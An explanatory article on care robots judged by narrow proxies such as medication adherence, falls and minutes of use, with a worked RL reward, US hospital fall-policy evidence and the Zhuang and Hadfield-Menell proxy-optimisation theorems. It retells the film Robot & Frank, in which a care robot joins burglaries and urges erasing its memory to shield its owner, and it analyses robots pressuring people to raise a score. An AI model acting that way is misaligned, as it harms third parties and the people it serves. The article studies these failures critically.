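# Care robots with narrow objectives: what a single health measure leaves out of a person's life

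## What care robots are and what they are told to achieve

An assistive robot helps a person with daily living, health or company. It is usually called a care robot when the person is old, ill or dependent on care. The term covers machines as different as a powered frame for lifting a resident out of bed, a talking doll, and a camera on wheels that patrols a corridor at night. Researchers have not agreed on a definition or a classification, and most of the machines they write about are prototypes or in early trials. Higgins, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty*, observe that few are in use despite abundant research. According to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), the closest thing many older adults have to a care robot, apart from a robot vacuum cleaner, is a speaker with a voice assistant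 such as Alexa.

Numbers are higher where public bodies pay. South Korean cities and districts hand out companion robots to old people who live alone. Japan has kept an official list of priority fields for care technology since 2012; the version in force since April 2025, which METI's *Priority Fields in the Use of Robot Technology for Long-term Care Revised* (2024) announced, has nine areas, among them lifting, toileting, bathing, eating, monitoring and support for people with dementia. (METI is Japan's economy ministry.)

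Makers and researchers tend to judge a care robot by one or two results they can count, such as doses taken on time, falls detected or minutes of use. These measures leave out much of a person's life, and a robot can score well on them while making the rest of that person's life worse.

### Touching, talking and watching

Guangming Daily's *从能用到好用，养老机器人还要迈几道坎* (2026) opens in a care home in Yizhuang, Beijing, where a robot is giving a woman moxibustion, a heat treatment from traditional Chinese medicine. It moves slowly along her back and warms points on her skin. Other residents ask whether it burns and whether it finds the right points, and she answers that it is warm and rather comfortable. Most robots that touch and move people are simpler. Transfer aids, some of which the care worker wears, take the weight when staff move a frail resident from bed to wheelchair. They are one of the main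 groups in Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, an account of a Stanford-led study of about 860 Japanese nursing homes. Other robots handle objects rather than people. *Assist-As-Needed* (Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues, 2025) mentions Care-O-bot, whose developers had it pick up and place household objects, and RAMCIP, which can deliver objects to a person and issue reminders.

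Some care robots do no physical work but can persuade people through conversation and reminders. Hyodol is a soft doll with pigtails that behaves like a grandchild. Its maker, also called Hyodol, says around 14,500 are in use in South Korea. The doll reminds its owner about meals and medication, converses through ChatGPT, and plays scripts that the company's head, Kim Ji-hee, based on interviews with older people. Arab News' *In aging South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) describes one of the earliest scripts, in which the doll complains when its owner comes home that it has waited all day, and begs to come along next time.

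Robots that watch and alert have the simplest task to describe. *Robots in Nursing Homes* (Malinsky, McNicoll and Gravenstein, 2025) describes a plan to send a wheeled robot called Temi round three dementia units in Rhode Island during evening and night shifts. It looks into each room once or twice an hour, and more often where a resident falls frequently. Software checks images from an infrared camera for a person who is on the floor or trying to get up. If it finds one, a tablet rings at the nurses' station and staff can look and speak through the robot. The robot also plays a message if a frequent faller is getting out of bed, asking them to sit down and wait for help. Simpler devices already monitor people at home. The city of Daejeon gave out Kumdori dolls to monitor the safety and health of 1,000 older people living alone, according to The Korea Times' *Competition heats up to attract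 elderly users in AI robot market* (2025).

Many machines mix these functions. In an apartment in Durham, New Hampshire, a slim, wheeled Stretch 4 robot comes several times a day to prompt Brian Marquis, who has dementia, to exercise, eat lunch or drink water. He and his partner call it Robbie. A laboratory at the University of New Hampshire (UNH) runs the pilot. The system monitors him through cameras, motion detectors and door sensors to decide when a prompt is due.

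### Objectives and what they leave out

Each of these machines has an objective, meaning whatever its makers build or train it to bring about. The objective may be a target in the product's specification or a set of rules, such as repeating a reminder every ten minutes until the person confirms the dose. It may also be a reward function, a formula that gives each situation or action a number. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system tries out actions and gradually settles on those that produce the highest total of these numbers over time.

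Nobody knows how to write "a good life" as a formula, so designers use a proxy measure, which is something they can measure in place of what people care about. One example is adherence, the degree to which a person follows a treatment as prescribed, which researchers often express as the share of doses taken on time. It is reasonable to want to measure this. In workshops that Higgins and colleagues held with older people, carers and health workers, participants asked for a robot that would confirm that a person had taken the medicine as well as remind them to take it.

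The problem is the specification gap, the difference between what the objective mentions and what matters to the person served. Anything the person values that the objective does not mention is an unmentioned attribute.

Take an invented case. A man of 78 takes a diuretic, a tablet that makes him urinate often, every morning at eight. Two mornings a week he sings in a choir at ten. A tablet at eight means getting up in the middle of rehearsal, perhaps more than once, so on choir days he wants to take it late, when he is home again. The makers of his robot score it on one thing only:

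on-time share = doses taken on time ÷ doses prescribed

If the man has his way, he takes five doses out of seven on time and the robot scores 71 percent. If he takes every tablet at eight, it scores 100 percent, whether he gives up the choir or goes and spends the morning looking for the toilet. The singing, the company and the embarrassment are unmentioned attributes, so they don't affect the score. Whether a delay of a few hours would harm this particular man is a question for his doctor, but the formula lowers the score by the same amount either way.

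The gap alone does him no harm. If the robot chimes at eight and then falls silent, he can ignore it and take the tablet at noon. He starts to lose something when the system pushes to raise the number, whether through more insistent reminders, messages to his daughter when his score is low, or phrases it has learned will make him give in.

### Reward, rules and trial results

The reward used to train a care robot, the product's rules and targets, and the outcome researchers choose for a trial can each leave out part of what matters in a person's life.

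In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance*, Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues (2025) print a complete training reward, which is rare. They trained a simulated robot caregiver to help a simulated person with dementia on a shopping trip, with tasks such as picking three items from a list. At each step, the person may be forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged, and the robot can do nothing, encourage ("Keep at it"), hint or instruct. The robot earns points as follows.

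| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Person is forgetful, confused or disengaged | −1 for each |
| Person is angry | −5 |
| Another attempt, or another time step | −1 for each |
| Person completes a subtask | +50 |
| Help given in completing it: none, encouragement, hint, instruction | 0, −1, −3, −5 |
| Robot skips a subtask after five failed attempts | −10 |
| Person completes the whole task | +20 |

This formula reflects more of the person's interests than the on-time share does. It counts the person's mood, and its penalty for hints and instructions trains the robot to help no more than it must, which the researchers intend to protect the person's independence. But no line in the table depends on whether the person wants to go shopping, and the simulation has no state for it. Someone who does not want soup today could appear only as disengaged or angry, and the trained robot responds to anger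 with encouragement. The researchers programmed encouragement to work well in the simulation, where it leaves an angry person still angry at the next step only 5 percent of the time. Under the formula's weights, it takes ten steps of anger to cancel the points for one completed subtask. With simulated shoppers, the trained robot earned about 140 points per run, against about 70 for one that chose its actions at random.

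Few care robots learn in this way. Gangaraju and colleagues describe existing robots for dementia care as typically following rule-based flows of interaction, and Yuan and colleagues note that in most studies of robots that help with daily tasks, a person operated the robot remotely. Hyodol runs on a general language model and written scripts. Many deployed robots therefore have no health reward to learn from. The gap often comes from what people left out of the rules, the language model's instructions or the product's target, and not from a learned policy (the rule for choosing actions that training produces).

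The medication robot that Gangaraju and colleagues built is a good example because its designers explicitly cared about autonomy. It is a Pepper, a humanoid about 1.2 metres tall, and the language model GPT-4o chooses its words. It starts with a plain reminder. If the person needs more help, it leads them to the pill bottle, points at it, talks them through opening it, taking the right number of pills and drinking water, and then asks for confirmation. The language model's written instructions cover difficult cases, such as a person who becomes distracted or expresses reluctance, and are meant to keep the person motivated to finish. The design therefore treats reluctance as an obstacle to finishing. If the man with the choir said "not now, I'm singing at ten", instructions like these would justify coaxing him. Whether Pepper would do so is unknown, because the team's first study took place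 in a laboratory with healthy adults and people who work in or around dementia care.

A product's stated target can have the same defect. UNH (2026) describes its home robot as one that delivers prompts about medication and exercise and "ensures that care recipients comply". Taken literally, that target leaves no room for a good reason to refuse. The robot in the Marquis apartment is milder than the description, since it asks Brian Marquis whether he wants to exercise now and waits for a yes or a no. The laboratory also writes rules for particular households. UNH reports that one participant gets a reminder to go for a walk with his wife when the temperature rises above 65 degrees Fahrenheit (18 Celsius), while in another home the system raises an alert if a husband recovering from a hip fracture tries to leave his bed at night. The walking rule includes time with his wife, which a step count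 would leave out. Rules also have an advantage over a trained policy because someone who knows the man could add "not on choir days", though that person would have to know about the choir and have the authority to change the rule.

The third place is the trial. In their plan for the Temi robot, Malinsky and colleagues define the main outcome as the share of falls that the robot correctly detects and reports, with success set at 95 percent. Other outcomes include false alarms (at most 10 percent of alerts) and the share of staff who agree that the system helps them provide safe care (at least 75 percent). These are sensible measures for a fall detector, but none of them covers what residents think of a machine that comes into their rooms at night and tells some of them to sit down. If the robot spots a resident getting up to use the toilet, that counts as a success. The plan also excludes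 residents who become agitated when the robot engages with them, which protects them but means that the results will describe people who tolerate the robot. The team does intend to check beforehand that residents feel comfortable with the robot, and to measure their satisfaction in a larger study later.

The South Korean province of South Jeolla gave 100 robot dogs to older people living alone and reported that depression scores fell and medication adherence rose (Kim, 2026, *AI robot dogs show clear results in easing depression among elderly*). Both results are welcome if they hold up. But if the invented man had been in a trial that reported only adherence, a robot that nagged him out of his choir would have looked better than one that left him in peace. The choice of outcome affects which robots a city or an insurer buys afterwards and what the maker tries to improve in the next version,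 though it does not change what a robot does on a given morning.

### "Robot & Frank"

The best-known fictional case is *Robot & Frank*, a 2012 American comedy-drama directed by Jake Schreier and written by Christopher D. Ford. Frank Weld, an ageing thief and ex-convict with worsening dementia, lives alone. His son, tired of visiting every week, buys him a robot programmed to improve his health through a fixed daily routine and mentally stimulating activities such as gardening. Frank dislikes the robot until he discovers that its program does not distinguish lawful hobbies from crimes, so it accepts lock-picking as exercise for his mind. Together they steal an antique copy of *Don Quixote* from the local library to impress the librarian, and then jewels from the rich developer in charge of the library's renovation. When the police close in, the robot persuades Frank to erase its memory, arguing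 that it exists only to help him and can now do so best by keeping him out of jail.

Unlike the choir singer, who loses something he values himself, Frank gets what he wants, at least for a while. The losses fall on the library and the developer, whose interests the robot's health objective does not mention. Giving more weight to Frank's wishes would not have prevented these losses, since the burglaries were his idea. The story is fiction, and Ford decided what the robot would do. The film illustrates how a health objective could leave out the law, but it is not evidence that any real care robot would behave this way.

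## Where single measures come from, and what one did in hospitals

Suppose the choir singer's daughter lives in another city and wants him to have a good old age. No product can provide that, but she can buy a robot that reports the share of tablets he takes on time. Her goal narrows to that percentage through a series of reasonable decisions.

A care robot's hardware is the first limit on what its objective can measure. A camera can detect a person lying on the floor, a switch in a pill box can register that the lid has opened, and any computer can log how long someone talks to it. No sensor can detect whether an old man enjoyed the singing. He could tell a researcher, but the questionnaire comes every few months, while the pill box gives a reading every morning. That reading is also indirect, because someone can open the lid without swallowing the tablet.

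An insurer or public agency then decides what it will pay for. It has reason to prefer events with a date and a code, such as a dose, a fall or a hospital admission, because it has to treat thousands of homes alike and an auditor has to be able to check the claims. Most care robots have not yet reached this stage. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports that Sung-ho Eun, an official at South Korea's health ministry, said in October 2026 that the government would move step by step from pilot projects in smart homes to supplying care robots, with public support such as vouchers.

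Trials narrow the choice further, because they are short. At the forum where Eun spoke, Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee of Cornell University presented a study that put a feeding robot in a home for one month. A month is far too little for falls. Shorr, Staggs and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the Hospital-Acquired Conditions Initiative on Falls and Physical Restraints*, counted 3.9 falls per 1,000 patient-days on US hospital wards at the start of a nine-year study and 3.0 at the end. A standard formula gives the number of days a trial must observe in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two daily rates, r₁ and r₂, at the usual 5 percent significance level:

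days per group ≈ 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Detecting the difference between 0.0039 and 0.0030 falls per person per day would take about 67,000 person-days of observation in each group. With 50 people in each group, the trial would have to run for more than three and a half years. Adherence is measured for every person every day, and a rise from 70 to 85 percent would probably show up in the same 100 people within a month or two. A researcher with a one-year grant therefore has a good reason to choose adherence.

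The last source of single measures is the buyer, who is often not the user. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Intuition Robotics has marketed its tabletop companion, ElliQ, since 2022 to older adults and to the relatives who care for them. In the Marquis household in New Hampshire, Brian's wife, Brenda, wrote to the university after the couple couldn't find enough home care staff. Momotaz Begum, the professor whose laboratory runs the pilot, told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News that she is trying to reduce the burden on caregivers. The invented daughter worries that nobody will hear a fall or check whether the tablets have been taken. She lives too far away to see the choir, and a weekly message with a high percentage in it reassures her.

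Five measures are common in work on care robots.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Doses taken on time, often inferred from an opened lid or a spoken "yes" | Side effects, and whatever the person gives up to keep to the schedule |
| Falls | Times a person ends up on the floor, or injuries from falling | Walking, strength, going out, getting to the toilet without asking |
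| Steps | Movements of a wrist, hip or phone | Where the person went and with whom, pain, everyone who uses a wheelchair |
| Loneliness score | Answers to a short questionnaire | Who the company is, whether visitors still come, people too confused to answer |
| Minutes of use | Time spent with the device | Whether the time did any good, and what the person would have done instead |

Projects often combine measures, as South Jeolla did in 2026 when it reported both depression scores and adherence for its robot dogs. A second or third measure helps only if it covers something the first one misses, and combining adherence with steps still does not measure anything about the choir.

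### ElliQ and time spent talking

ElliQ looks like a desk lamp with a touch screen beside it. It runs on large language models, detects when its user is nearby and starts conversations. It also tracks medication, offers to set up calls, and can notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell. Intuition Robotics designed it for people who live alone and are socially isolated.

New York State began a pilot of ElliQ in 2022, and Washington State began one in 2024. In 2026 Washington started to reimburse ElliQ through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Berlinger and colleagues, who give these dates, report no outcome figures for the pilots. They write that nobody yet has data that follow the same older adults' use of AI tools over time, and that ways of evaluating the tools are limited. Two of the paper's seven authors work for Intuition Robotics, one of them as its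 chief executive.

Loneliness scores can improve after people receive a companion robot even if the robot does nothing. People tend to accept one when they are at their loneliest, and some would feel better a few months later without it. Those who dislike the robot are more likely to return it, and then they no longer answer the questionnaire. A convincing figure for loneliness would need a comparison group of similar people who are still waiting for a robot and answer the same questionnaire. Researchers can correct for the dropouts by continuing to survey people who returned their robots.

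Minutes of use require none of this work, since the device logs them. They are also useful to a maker, because an unused robot helps nobody. But a woman might spend three hours a day with ElliQ because she enjoys it, or because her sister has stopped phoning. Berlinger and colleagues note that gerontologists involved in AI development object to measuring benefit by engagement alone. One of them, Walter Boot, observes that researchers don't yet know whether using AI brings older adults lasting health benefits, or which kinds of AI would.

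Intuition Robotics takes a similar position in its published code of ethics. The company promises that users will stay in charge of goals a caregiver suggests, that ElliQ will create opportunities for contact with other people, and that it "limits its overtures for interaction with the user on a daily basis". Berlinger and colleagues read this limit as a rejection of measures that put talking to a machine above talking to people. The code gives no number, so an outsider cannot check whether ElliQ keeps to the limit. As worded, the limit restricts only how often the robot approaches the user, who can still talk to it for as long as she likes. That seems right for someone who enjoys the conversation, but it does little for a person who already talks to nobody else.

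### What older people and care workers ask for

Makers could also ask people what they want a robot for. Kim Young-sun, a gerontologist at Kyung Hee University in Seoul, presented two such surveys at the October 2026 forum, and The Korea Daily reported the results.

In September her institute surveyed 104 people aged 65 and over who live in the community. Their strongest demand was for safety and help in emergencies. Checks while they use the bathroom or bathe ranked first at 32.7 percent. Help with getting to the bathroom at night and help with the effects of cognitive decline, such as gas left on, unlocked doors and wandering, tied for second at 30.8 percent, a difference of only two people.

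The institute also questioned 115 nursing home workers in August and September. They ranked moving and transferring people first, for instance from bed to wheelchair. They also find this work the most burdensome (72.3 points out of 100). The robot function they wanted most, at 39.1 percent, was walking with residents and supporting them so that they don't fall.

Older people therefore do want protection from falls, and a maker who chooses falls as a measure is addressing a concern they share. But they also had worries that a fall count would not measure. The most common was that the robot would be hard to use (41.3 percent), while 31.7 percent disliked the idea of a robot touching their body and 29.8 percent feared that fewer people would come to see them. Unlike a fall alarm, the workers' favourite function also lets the resident walk, which matters on a ward.

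### The 2008 payment rule

Care robots are too new to show what happens when institutions push for years to improve one health measure, but US hospitals have pushed to reduce falls since 2008.

Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays a hospital a set price for each stay, based largely on the patient's diagnosis. A patient who broke a hip by falling on the ward used to move into a higher-priced category, so the hospital recovered part of the cost. In October 2008 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, stopped these extra payments for eight complications that the government considered reasonably preventable, including injuries from falls. Medicare still paid the basic price of the stay. In early assessments, the whole policy had very little financial effect, according to Waters, Daniels and colleagues (2015) in *Effect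 of Medicare's Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions*.

Hospitals already had tested routines for preventing some of the eight, such as bloodstream infections from catheters in large veins. They had none for falls, but still had to reduce the number of them. In the rule, which Waters and colleagues quote, CMS wrote that "we have not identified specific prevention guidelines" and said it looked forward to research that would help.

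Within a year, Inouye, Brown and Tinetti (2009) warned in *Medicare nonpayment, hospital falls, and unintended consequences* that the rule put preventing falls in conflict with the more important goal of getting patients to move.

Congress then added a harsher penalty in the Affordable Care Act, under which CMS cuts Medicare payments by 1 percent for the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores on hospital-acquired conditions. That hurts because nearly a third of US hospitals were running at a loss, according to American Hospital Association figures in KFF Health News' *‘Fear Of Falling’*. *Cost of Inpatient Falls and Cost-Benefit Analysis* explains that falls affect the score only through hip fractures, one of ten components in a composite, and that most other major fall injuries, including fractured skulls, don't count.

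### Alarms and bed rest

A payment rule affects patients through managers and nurses. Barbara King, a nursing researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, studied how nurses responded to the many messages about falls that hospitals sent them after 2008. The pressure to have no falls at all made some nurses fearful, and after a fall some stopped letting patients move on their own. Kenneth Covinsky, a geriatrician at the University of California, San Francisco, told KFF Health News that nurses expect blame if anyone falls while in their care, so they tell patients not to move.

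Hospitals also used more bed alarms. A bed alarm is usually a pressure pad that sounds, or pages a nurse, when the patient gets up. In *Impact of the CMS no-pay policy on hospital-acquired fall prevention*, Fehlberg, Lucero and colleagues (2017) used electronic records from four hospitals from 2005 to 2010 to compare the use of bed alarms, sitters who stay with a patient, room changes and physical restraints before and after the rule. They report a significant rise only for bed alarms. After adjustment, the odds that a nurse used one were 2.3 times as high as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 3.9). Four hospitals are a small sample, but research interest in alarms also grew. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls*, a 2026 review, includes no US hospital study from the decade before 2008 and 13 from the decade after.

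The alarms probably do little to prevent falls. A 2018 Cochrane review, a systematic summary of trials, pooled two studies and found that patients with alarms were 0.93 times as likely to fall as patients without them. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty* reports that the confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 2.24, so the true effect could be a large benefit or considerable harm. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) cites observations that 52 percent of activations are false alarms, and that a nurse who is not already in the room takes 65 seconds on average to respond. A patient hurrying to the toilet can get up in that time.

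Dorothy Twigg was in her eighties, living alone and cooking for herself, when she spent three days in an Ohio hospital after a dizzy spell. Her bed had side rails and a motion alarm, and the staff let her up only to use a commode beside it. Her cousin told KFF Health News that Twigg was livid, and that she left the hospital so weak that she needed three months of rehabilitation to walk and look after herself again. The same thing happened at least five times in two years.

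Many patients besides Twigg lose abilities in hospital. In Covinsky's research, a third of patients aged 70 and over left hospital more disabled than when they arrived. Their illnesses must account for some of that loss, but bed rest plausibly adds to it, because muscles weaken within days and weaker patients are more likely to get hurt in a fall.

Matthew Growdon, Ronald Shorr and Sharon Inouye argued against limiting hospital patients' movement to prevent falls in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in April 2017. Hebrew SeniorLife's *Limiting Patient Mobility in Hospitals May Do More Harm than Good* summarises their argument that there is little proof that keeping patients still prevents falls, that it raises the risk of other serious harm, and that helping patients move may prevent injuries in the long run. They wanted CMS to develop quality measures that promote mobility, for example through supervised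 walks with walking aids and trained staff or volunteers. They accepted that falls matter, but objected to a system in which hospitals lose money when a patient falls but not when a patient loses the ability to walk.

There is some evidence that hospitals can get patients moving safely. In a study of the Hospital Elder Life Program, which sends people to help older patients move about, nobody reported a fall while staff or volunteers were helping. In 2015 King studied a 26-bed unit where nurses encouraged patients to get up and recorded how often and how far they walked. The patients walked more.

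### How much the rule changed

Shorr, one of the three authors, also led the largest study of falls and restraints under the rule. The study covered 2,862 nursing units in 734 hospitals from 2006 to 2015. Injurious falls dropped from 1.0 to 0.6 per 1,000 patient-days. The team had expected that hospitals might restrain more patients, but the share of patients in physical restraints fell from 1.6 to 0.6 percent.

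The rule explains at most part of the decline in falls. Total falls, injurious falls and restraint use were all declining before October 2008. Total falls declined by 1.5 percent a year before the rule and by 3.7 percent a year over the seven years after it. Injurious falls declined by 4.5 percent a year before the rule and by 7.7 percent a year after it. Restraint use kept declining, but more slowly. Shorr and colleagues had no control group and say that other policies may have influenced the results. Waters and colleagues, who followed 1,381 hospitals only until the end of 2010, found no significant change in the trend for injurious falls, but the trends for two kinds of infection improved by 10 and 11 percent after the rule. They explain that hospitals knew how to prevent those infections, which suggests that pressure on a measure works best when people already have a sound way to improve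 it.

Neither team measured how much patients walked. This limits what anyone can conclude from the lower fall rate, because a fall rate is a product of two things:

falls per day = falls per hour on one's feet × hours on one's feet per day

A ward can reduce falls by making walking safer or by having patients walk less, and the fall statistics don't show which it did. Hospitals had a reason to avoid restraints, since CMS already used them as a quality indicator, but nobody was counting the hours patients spent in bed because an alarm went off whenever they moved.

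A study that KFF Health News cites found that older patients who had been able to walk before admission spent 83 percent of their stay in bed. The researchers collected those data in 2006 and 2007, before the rule existed, so the rule cannot be the only cause. Patients also stay in bed because of pain, drips, catheters, a lack of staff to help, and embarrassment at walking down a corridor in a flimsy gown. Nancy Foster of the American Hospital Association conceded that limits on mobility might have been an unintended consequence of the rule, but said that the people she heard from were getting patients up. The evidence that the rule led to more alarms is fairly good, but the evidence that it led to less walking consists mostly of interviews and clinical judgement.

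Pu and colleagues later randomised 18 wards in Melbourne either to reduce their use of bed and chair alarms or to stop using them. Managers and clinicians from the hospitals had agreed beforehand that alarms would be worth using only if they prevented at least two falls per 1,000 bed-days. On wards that cut back, the estimated increase was 0.22 falls per 1,000 bed-days, with an upper confidence limit of 2.00, just below the threshold. On wards told to stop, the estimate was 0.90 and the upper limit 3.68, so an increase above the threshold remains possible. Patients on those wards reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less. The threshold was generous, given that US wards in Shorr's study had only about three falls per 1,000 patient-days in total. The trial shows at most that hospitals can use fewer alarms without a large rise in falls.

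Kissane, Knowles and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship Between Mobility and Falls in the Hospital Setting*, studied mobility and falls at a hospital in Providence, Rhode Island, that was encouraging patients to move. They conclude that more mobility went with fewer falls. Their weekly data support a weaker claim, because the correlation was not statistically significant after they adjusted for trends over time. The pandemic also disrupted the project. They found no sign that getting patients up caused more falls, but a study of one hospital could easily miss a modest effect.

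### What US hospitals count in 2026

Medicare's quality measures now include mobility, though in a weaker form than falls. Since 2025 hospitals have had to report on an Age-Friendly Hospital measure, which affects payment from fiscal year 2027 (Advisory Board, 2026). Hospitals answer yes or no to a list of statements, given in the John A. Hartford Foundation's *Overview of Age-Friendly Hospital Measure*. These include that they screen older patients for problems with mobility, thinking and nutrition, and that they respond with plans that include "encouraging early mobility". Hospitals also confirm that they collect fall rates for older patients.

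A hospital can answer yes without knowing how many of its patients are walking. The measure belongs to a programme that pays hospitals for reporting, and Advisory Board notes that it is not part of the scheme that adjusts payments for performance. It moves towards what Growdon, Shorr and Inouye asked for, but it checks whether hospitals have procedures, while they wanted patients to be up and walking.

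Meanwhile, hospitals are starting to measure falls more exactly. A newer measure, Falls with Injury, uses electronic records to count moderate and major injuries, from sprains and open wounds to fractures and internal bleeding. In April 2026, Joint Commission's *Questions and Answers* (2026) described it as optional for that year and proposed to become mandatory from 2028. CMS settled the general policy on 31 July. According to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), electronic measures of hospital harm become mandatory after two years of reporting, starting with payments for fiscal year 2030. The 1 percent penalty is unchanged. Hospitals will have a detailed count of patients injured in falls, but only a yes or no on whether they encourage patients to move.

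### A robot scored on falls

The arithmetic of falls is the same at home as on a ward. A hypothetical woman spends four hours a day on her feet and falls once every 730 of those hours, or twice a year. Her robot warns her to sit down whenever she gets up, and she eventually spends only two hours a day on her feet. She now falls once a year, which would count as a success in a three-month trial. If she then weakens until she falls once every 365 hours on her feet, she is back to two falls a year and walks half as much as she used to.

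Temi, the night patrol robot, could have this effect through its message to frequent fallers. With enough staff, the message leads to an escorted walk to the toilet, but on a short-staffed night shift it amounts to an order to stay put. Bed alarms go wrong in the same way. The Rhode Island plan scores Temi on detecting falls, so its score doesn't rise when a resident sits still all evening. If a nursing home or insurer paid the maker for fewer falls, the maker would benefit from residents sitting still.

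Nurses changed their behaviour after a fall because they feared being blamed for the next one, whereas a robot that follows fixed rules behaves the same way after a fall as before. The fall score would instead put pressure on the company, which might make the warnings louder or more frequent in the next version. A robot that learns from the score could change its behaviour without anyone deciding that it should. Nurses also had a general duty to their patients and a separate reason to avoid restraints, and both limited what they would do to lower the score. A learning robot has such limits only if its designers build them in.

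At home a person can ignore the robot and get up, which is harder for a hospital patient with side rails and a drip. But a hospital stay usually lasts days, while a robot may stay in a home for years, so even mild discouragement from walking has much longer to cause harm.

Care robots could track walking more easily than hospitals could in 2008. King found that hospitals struggled to track it because nurses lacked time and the electronic records had no good place for it. A system that can detect someone getting out of a chair could also log how long she stays on her feet. Its maker could then report that time alongside her falls as a balancing measure, a second number that shows whether improving the first is causing harm elsewhere.

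## Why improving part of what matters can reduce the whole

A robot that keeps a woman in her chair lowers her fall count by reducing her time on her feet, which nobody measures. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a mathematical model of this kind of trade-off and proved when it must end badly in the model. Whether their results hold for a particular care robot depends on how well the robot and the person's life fit the model's assumptions, and often they fit poorly.

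### Four attributes and a limit

The model represents a person's situation as a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), called attributes, one for each thing the person cares about. U(s) is the situation's overall value to the person, and it rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ, the lowest level it can reach. Time, energy and money are limited, so a situation is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C measures the resources needed beyond those available and also rises with every attribute.

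The robot receives an objective Ũ that depends on only J of the L attributes. It changes the situation gradually until Ũ is as close as possible to its highest value. The robot has no reason to protect the attributes that its objective leaves out, though nothing in the model makes it hostile.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four attributes, and a limit on the sum of their squares represents users' finite attention. When the website was optimized for only two of the attributes, total value eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two were chosen.

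The same formulas can describe the choir singer using four attributes, each with a minimum of zero: doses on time (d), getting out (g), company (c) and a say over his own day (a).

value = d + g + c + a, where d² + g² + c² + a² ≤ 100

Because the attributes are squared, each further point uses more of the limit than the last. Raising an attribute from 2 to 3 uses 5 units, and raising it from 8 to 9 uses 17.

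He starts at (2, 5, 5, 5), which is worth 17 and leaves 21 units unused. His robot's only objective is d. Until d reaches 5, the robot can raise it with the unused units, and he gives up nothing. After that, the robot can increase doses only by reducing the other three. Suppose it reduces them equally.

| Doses on time | Each of the other three | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 17 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
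| 8 | 3.5 | 18.4 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

No possible situation is worth more than 20. At a dose score of 8, the man is worse off than at his peak but still better off than before the robot came, so a trial that ended there would show a benefit even if it measured all four attributes. He is back at 17 when the dose score reaches about 8.8, although the robot's score has risen throughout.

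The figures are invented, and nobody can measure precisely how much say a person has over their day. But the shape of the curve, which rises at first and then falls, carries over to other cases.

### The two theorems

**Theorem 1.** If optimisation settles at a situation s\*, then s\*ₖ = bₖ for every unmentioned attribute k.

In words, everything the objective leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. Suppose the robot had settled while the man still had slightly more company than the minimum. It could reduce his company slightly, which lowers C, and use the slack to deliver slightly more doses on time. Its score would rise, so it could not have settled there. The argument does not depend on U, so it holds for any attribute the objective leaves out, however much he treasures it.

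Theorem 1 does not establish whether a person ends up worse off than they started. The singer ends at (10, 0, 0, 0), which is worth 10, and has lost 7. Someone who started at (1, 2, 2, 2), which is worth 7, would have gained 3 by ending at the same point.

The other theorem concerns how far the person's total value can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation *u-costly* if maximising the objective reduces that total to u or lower.

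**Theorem 2.** The set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact for every u if and only if, for every u, every continuous objective that rises with each of the J < L attributes it mentions, and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

Compact here means closed and bounded. Roughly, nobody can keep changing a life in one direction forever, because eventually the change becomes impossible or leaves the person below u. When this condition holds, any incomplete objective can make the person arbitrarily badly off, provided that something it omits can fall far enough.

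The proof extends the earlier swap. Among the situations worth at least u, compactness guarantees one where the robot's score is highest. If an attribute the objective doesn't mention can still fall from there, the robot can trade some of it for a higher score. The highest possible score therefore lies in situations worth less than u, and so does any score close enough to it. Conversely, when the compactness condition fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete objective that a robot can push to the maximum while the person's value keeps returning to u or above.

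How much a person loses when only one attribute is optimised depends on how low the others can fall. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Value is x + y, the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the objective is x alone. If beauty cannot fall below 0, optimisation ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. That is worse for a person who started at (3, 3), with a total of 6, and slightly better for one who started at (2, 2), with a total of 4. If beauty can fall to −5, happiness rises only to 4.32 and the total drops to −0.7. If beauty can fall to −10, the total is −5.7 and happiness is still 4.32 to two decimals.

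Neth objects that Theorem 2 therefore shows only what would happen if floors were low, and in many cases they aren't. In care, some floors are probably low. For example, visits from a man's daughter can become worse for him than no visits at all if the two of them quarrel about his tablets every time.

Neth also points out that compactness excludes any value function with a worst possible level, although harm can occur under such functions too. He proposes another condition, *Actual Balance*, which holds when some attribute the objective doesn't mention is now above its minimum, and every possible situation with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Together with Theorem 1, this condition implies that full optimisation leaves the person worse off than today.

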